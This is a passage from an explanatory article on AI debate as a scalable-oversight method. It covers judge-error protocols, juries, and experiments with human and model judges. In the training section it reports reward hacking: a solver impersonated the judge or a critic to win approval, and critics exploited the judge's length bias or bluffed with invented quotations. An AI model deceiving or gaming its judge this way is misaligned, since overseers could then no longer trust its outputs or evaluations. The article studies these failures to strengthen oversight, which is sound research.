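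If Alice's claim is false, her false answers must form one of those sets, so each pick has at least a 1 in ρ chance of being a false answer. Over d levels, a single run catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. Bob doesn't need to know which answers are false. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, the minimum probability is 1 in 64, and about 190 runs would catch a false claim 95 per cent of the time. The full tree would have 216,000 leaves if every claim divided into 60.

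For the claim that needs all 100 leaves, every leaf has a weight of 1 and the sensitivity is 100. If a single leaf is false, a run catches it 1 per cent of the time, as often as inspecting one leaf at random would. Li, Xun and colleagues also proved that no protocol that can only ask the human questions and see the answers can do substantially better.

This protocol's guarantee holds for every individual question, whereas the guarantee for prover-estimator debate holds only on average. But this protocol also assumes that the human judge is never wrong about a leaf. Choosing the path at random would stop Bob from steering towards leaves that the judge gets wrong, if somebody else makes the draw. However, the debate is run many times, and if the judge wrongly rejected 1 per cent of true leaves, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 190 runs about 85 per cent of the time. Forgiving an occasional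 loss would not help much, because a false claim might lose only 1.6 per cent of runs, which is hard to distinguish from an honest Alice's 1 per cent. Alice also still decides how to divide the question, so a dishonest Alice could put her false answers on leaves that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Allowing for systematic human error

Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) have proposed ways to drop the assumption of a perfect judge. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) assumes only that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, though nobody knows which. Before the debate, Bob marks a set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If the debate reaches a marked question, Bob may replace the human's answer with any other. Alice can then win only with an argument that would still hold if the human's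 answers to any set of questions of that size were replaced.

This trades usefulness for safety, much as the stability condition does. In the example with 100 necessary leaves, the true claim loses if Bob marks just one of them. Bob would have to mark ten to overturn the majority of the 60 studies.

Nobody can list every possible question, so Irving suggested freezing a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Cliff would determine whether to mark any given question, and the developers would check a sample of questions to make sure Cliff does not mark too many. Cliff would need to have worked through much of the debate in advance, and Irving was unsure how to avoid this requirement.

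The judge's error rate ε also depends on which questions are counted. People might be wrong on only 0.1 per cent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters could steer most debates into that 0.1 per cent. Developers can see which questions the debaters reach, but they still have to assume that people answer most of those correctly.

Wei Dai, commenting on the proposal, worried that it could reject too much, because the questions that bear on any one claim are a tiny share of all questions and Bob might be able to mark every one of them. Dai also asked how to measure ε when nobody knows the right answers. Irving suggested comparing ordinary judgements with those of larger, more expert teams with more time. Failing that, developers could raise ε until debate stops making progress on the work they need, then lower it slightly. Irving acknowledged that this fallback sets ε by competitiveness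 rather than safety.

Buhl and colleagues prefer to improve the judgements themselves. Developers could hold trial debates in mathematics and compare the verdicts with known answers. In other fields, they could look for familiar biases. They could also give judges better tools, or let debaters block types of claim that people often get wrong. In the filter report, that might mean barring any leaf that depends on a table with two header rows, which would also exclude whatever those tables contain. Buhl and colleagues expect reliable human input to be one of the hardest parts of their safety case, which covers only settings where a few mistakes can do little harm.

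A further proposal is to replace the single judge with a jury. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues showed in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argued that a diverse jury might prevent this. In the example of the 100 leaves, a majority vote of three jurors with independent errors would cut the knowledgeable critic's chance of winning from 63 to about 3 per cent, the same reduction as for random errors over 100 steps. If the jurors all erred on the same questions, the jury would be no better than one judge.

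### Training against a fallible judge

Most experiments on debate use fixed models. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained the debaters in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, so the debaters could learn the judge's errors. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model's verdicts replace human ratings. Reward hacking occurs when the model being trained gets good verdicts by exploiting the judge's mistakes.

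The Google DeepMind team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself and did not change during training. In the baseline, the model acted as a solver by writing a solution, and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic, writing a short attack on the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

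Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the solver's accuracy fell. The solver learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and did so in about 90 per cent of its solutions by the time training was 30 per cent complete. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as accurate as before for much longer, and the solver's accuracy stayed at its peak.

| Source of reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
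|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

The two-point gain in best accuracy is small. Keeping that accuracy as training continues matters more, because developers who lack the right answers cannot tell when to stop.

The researchers got this result only after restricting the critic. In early trials without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks, which the judge favoured because of their length, and soon won on almost every problem. Like the knowledgeable critic in the 100-leaf example, it beat right answers by exploiting a predictable weakness of the judge. Kenton and colleagues think debate training leads to this outcome unless something restrains the players. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented it but also kept the critic from explaining subtle mistakes.

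When the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting it to fewer than 50 words, critics bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The judge often believed them, but giving the solver a reply restored much of the lost accuracy. In another test, the researchers rewarded critics for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, whether that meant defending a solution or attacking it. The same model could learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but the critics learned slowly, apparently because this judge was hard to convince of the correct verdict.

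Kenton and colleagues also asked the solver for short numbered steps, without a critic. Accuracy peaked lower than in the baseline and then fell quickly, perhaps because the format hindered the mathematics.

Kenton and colleagues' results do not settle whether training usually makes debate safer. They report that Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on easier problems and found that the solver became more accurate while the critic increasingly exploited the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference in results partly to Wells and colleagues' model, which could already solve most of the problems before training.

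### Judges who check and judges who defer

A critic can help without any training, but only if the judge uses the criticism well. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of a strong debating model and a weaker judge on programming problems and abstract grid puzzles. The critic could agree with the proposed answer. In three pairs, the share of wrong answers the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points when the critic was added, while the share of right answers it rejected changed little. The critic made no difference in the other two pairs.

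In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's objections, for example by working through a suggested counterexample. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking once it had seen a critic's argument. Because the experiment had only five pairs and these two differences occurred together, it cannot show which matters more. Further rounds of argument after the critic's first objection brought no measurable improvement.

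People may gain more from debate than models do. In several experiments, Carro and colleagues asked 507 people to choose between a true and a false statement about little-known developments in science and technology. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements. Reading a debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, while hearing from a single adviser, who might be arguing for either side, did not help. But the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken general belief about the topic, and accuracy began below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. If participants had simply dropped those beliefs and guessed, accuracy would have risen by about half as much.

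Among model judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3 to 78.9, a drop that could be due to chance. Juries with weighted voting raised people's accuracy from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent, but no form of jury significantly improved the models' accuracy, even with more judges. Judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when they discussed a case with similar judges, but the reverse was true in diverse groups. In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), models that played human-like characters judged 78.5 per cent of claims correctly after a debate, compared with 70.1 per cent for people.

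Some predictable errors are easy to remove once they are found. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that judges significantly favour whoever speaks second when debaters take turns. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both sides write at the same time and showing each debate in both orders. This works because the error depends on the form of the debate, but there is no such general remedy for an error that depends on the content of a leaf, such as a misread table.

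None of these experiments varied how hard the leaves were. The trained and untrained models debated whole solutions or statements, and never divided a question until a single leaf remained. Barnes and Christiano's human debaters did divide their questions, but the researchers did not compare easy leaves with hard ones. Kenton and colleagues came closest by weakening the judge, which made every problem harder relative to the judge's ability. The weaker judge was easier to exploit. A direct test would train critics against a judge on leaves ranging from reading one number off a page to weighing a trial's statistics, and measure how often the critics find a true leaf that the judge rejects at each level of difficulty.
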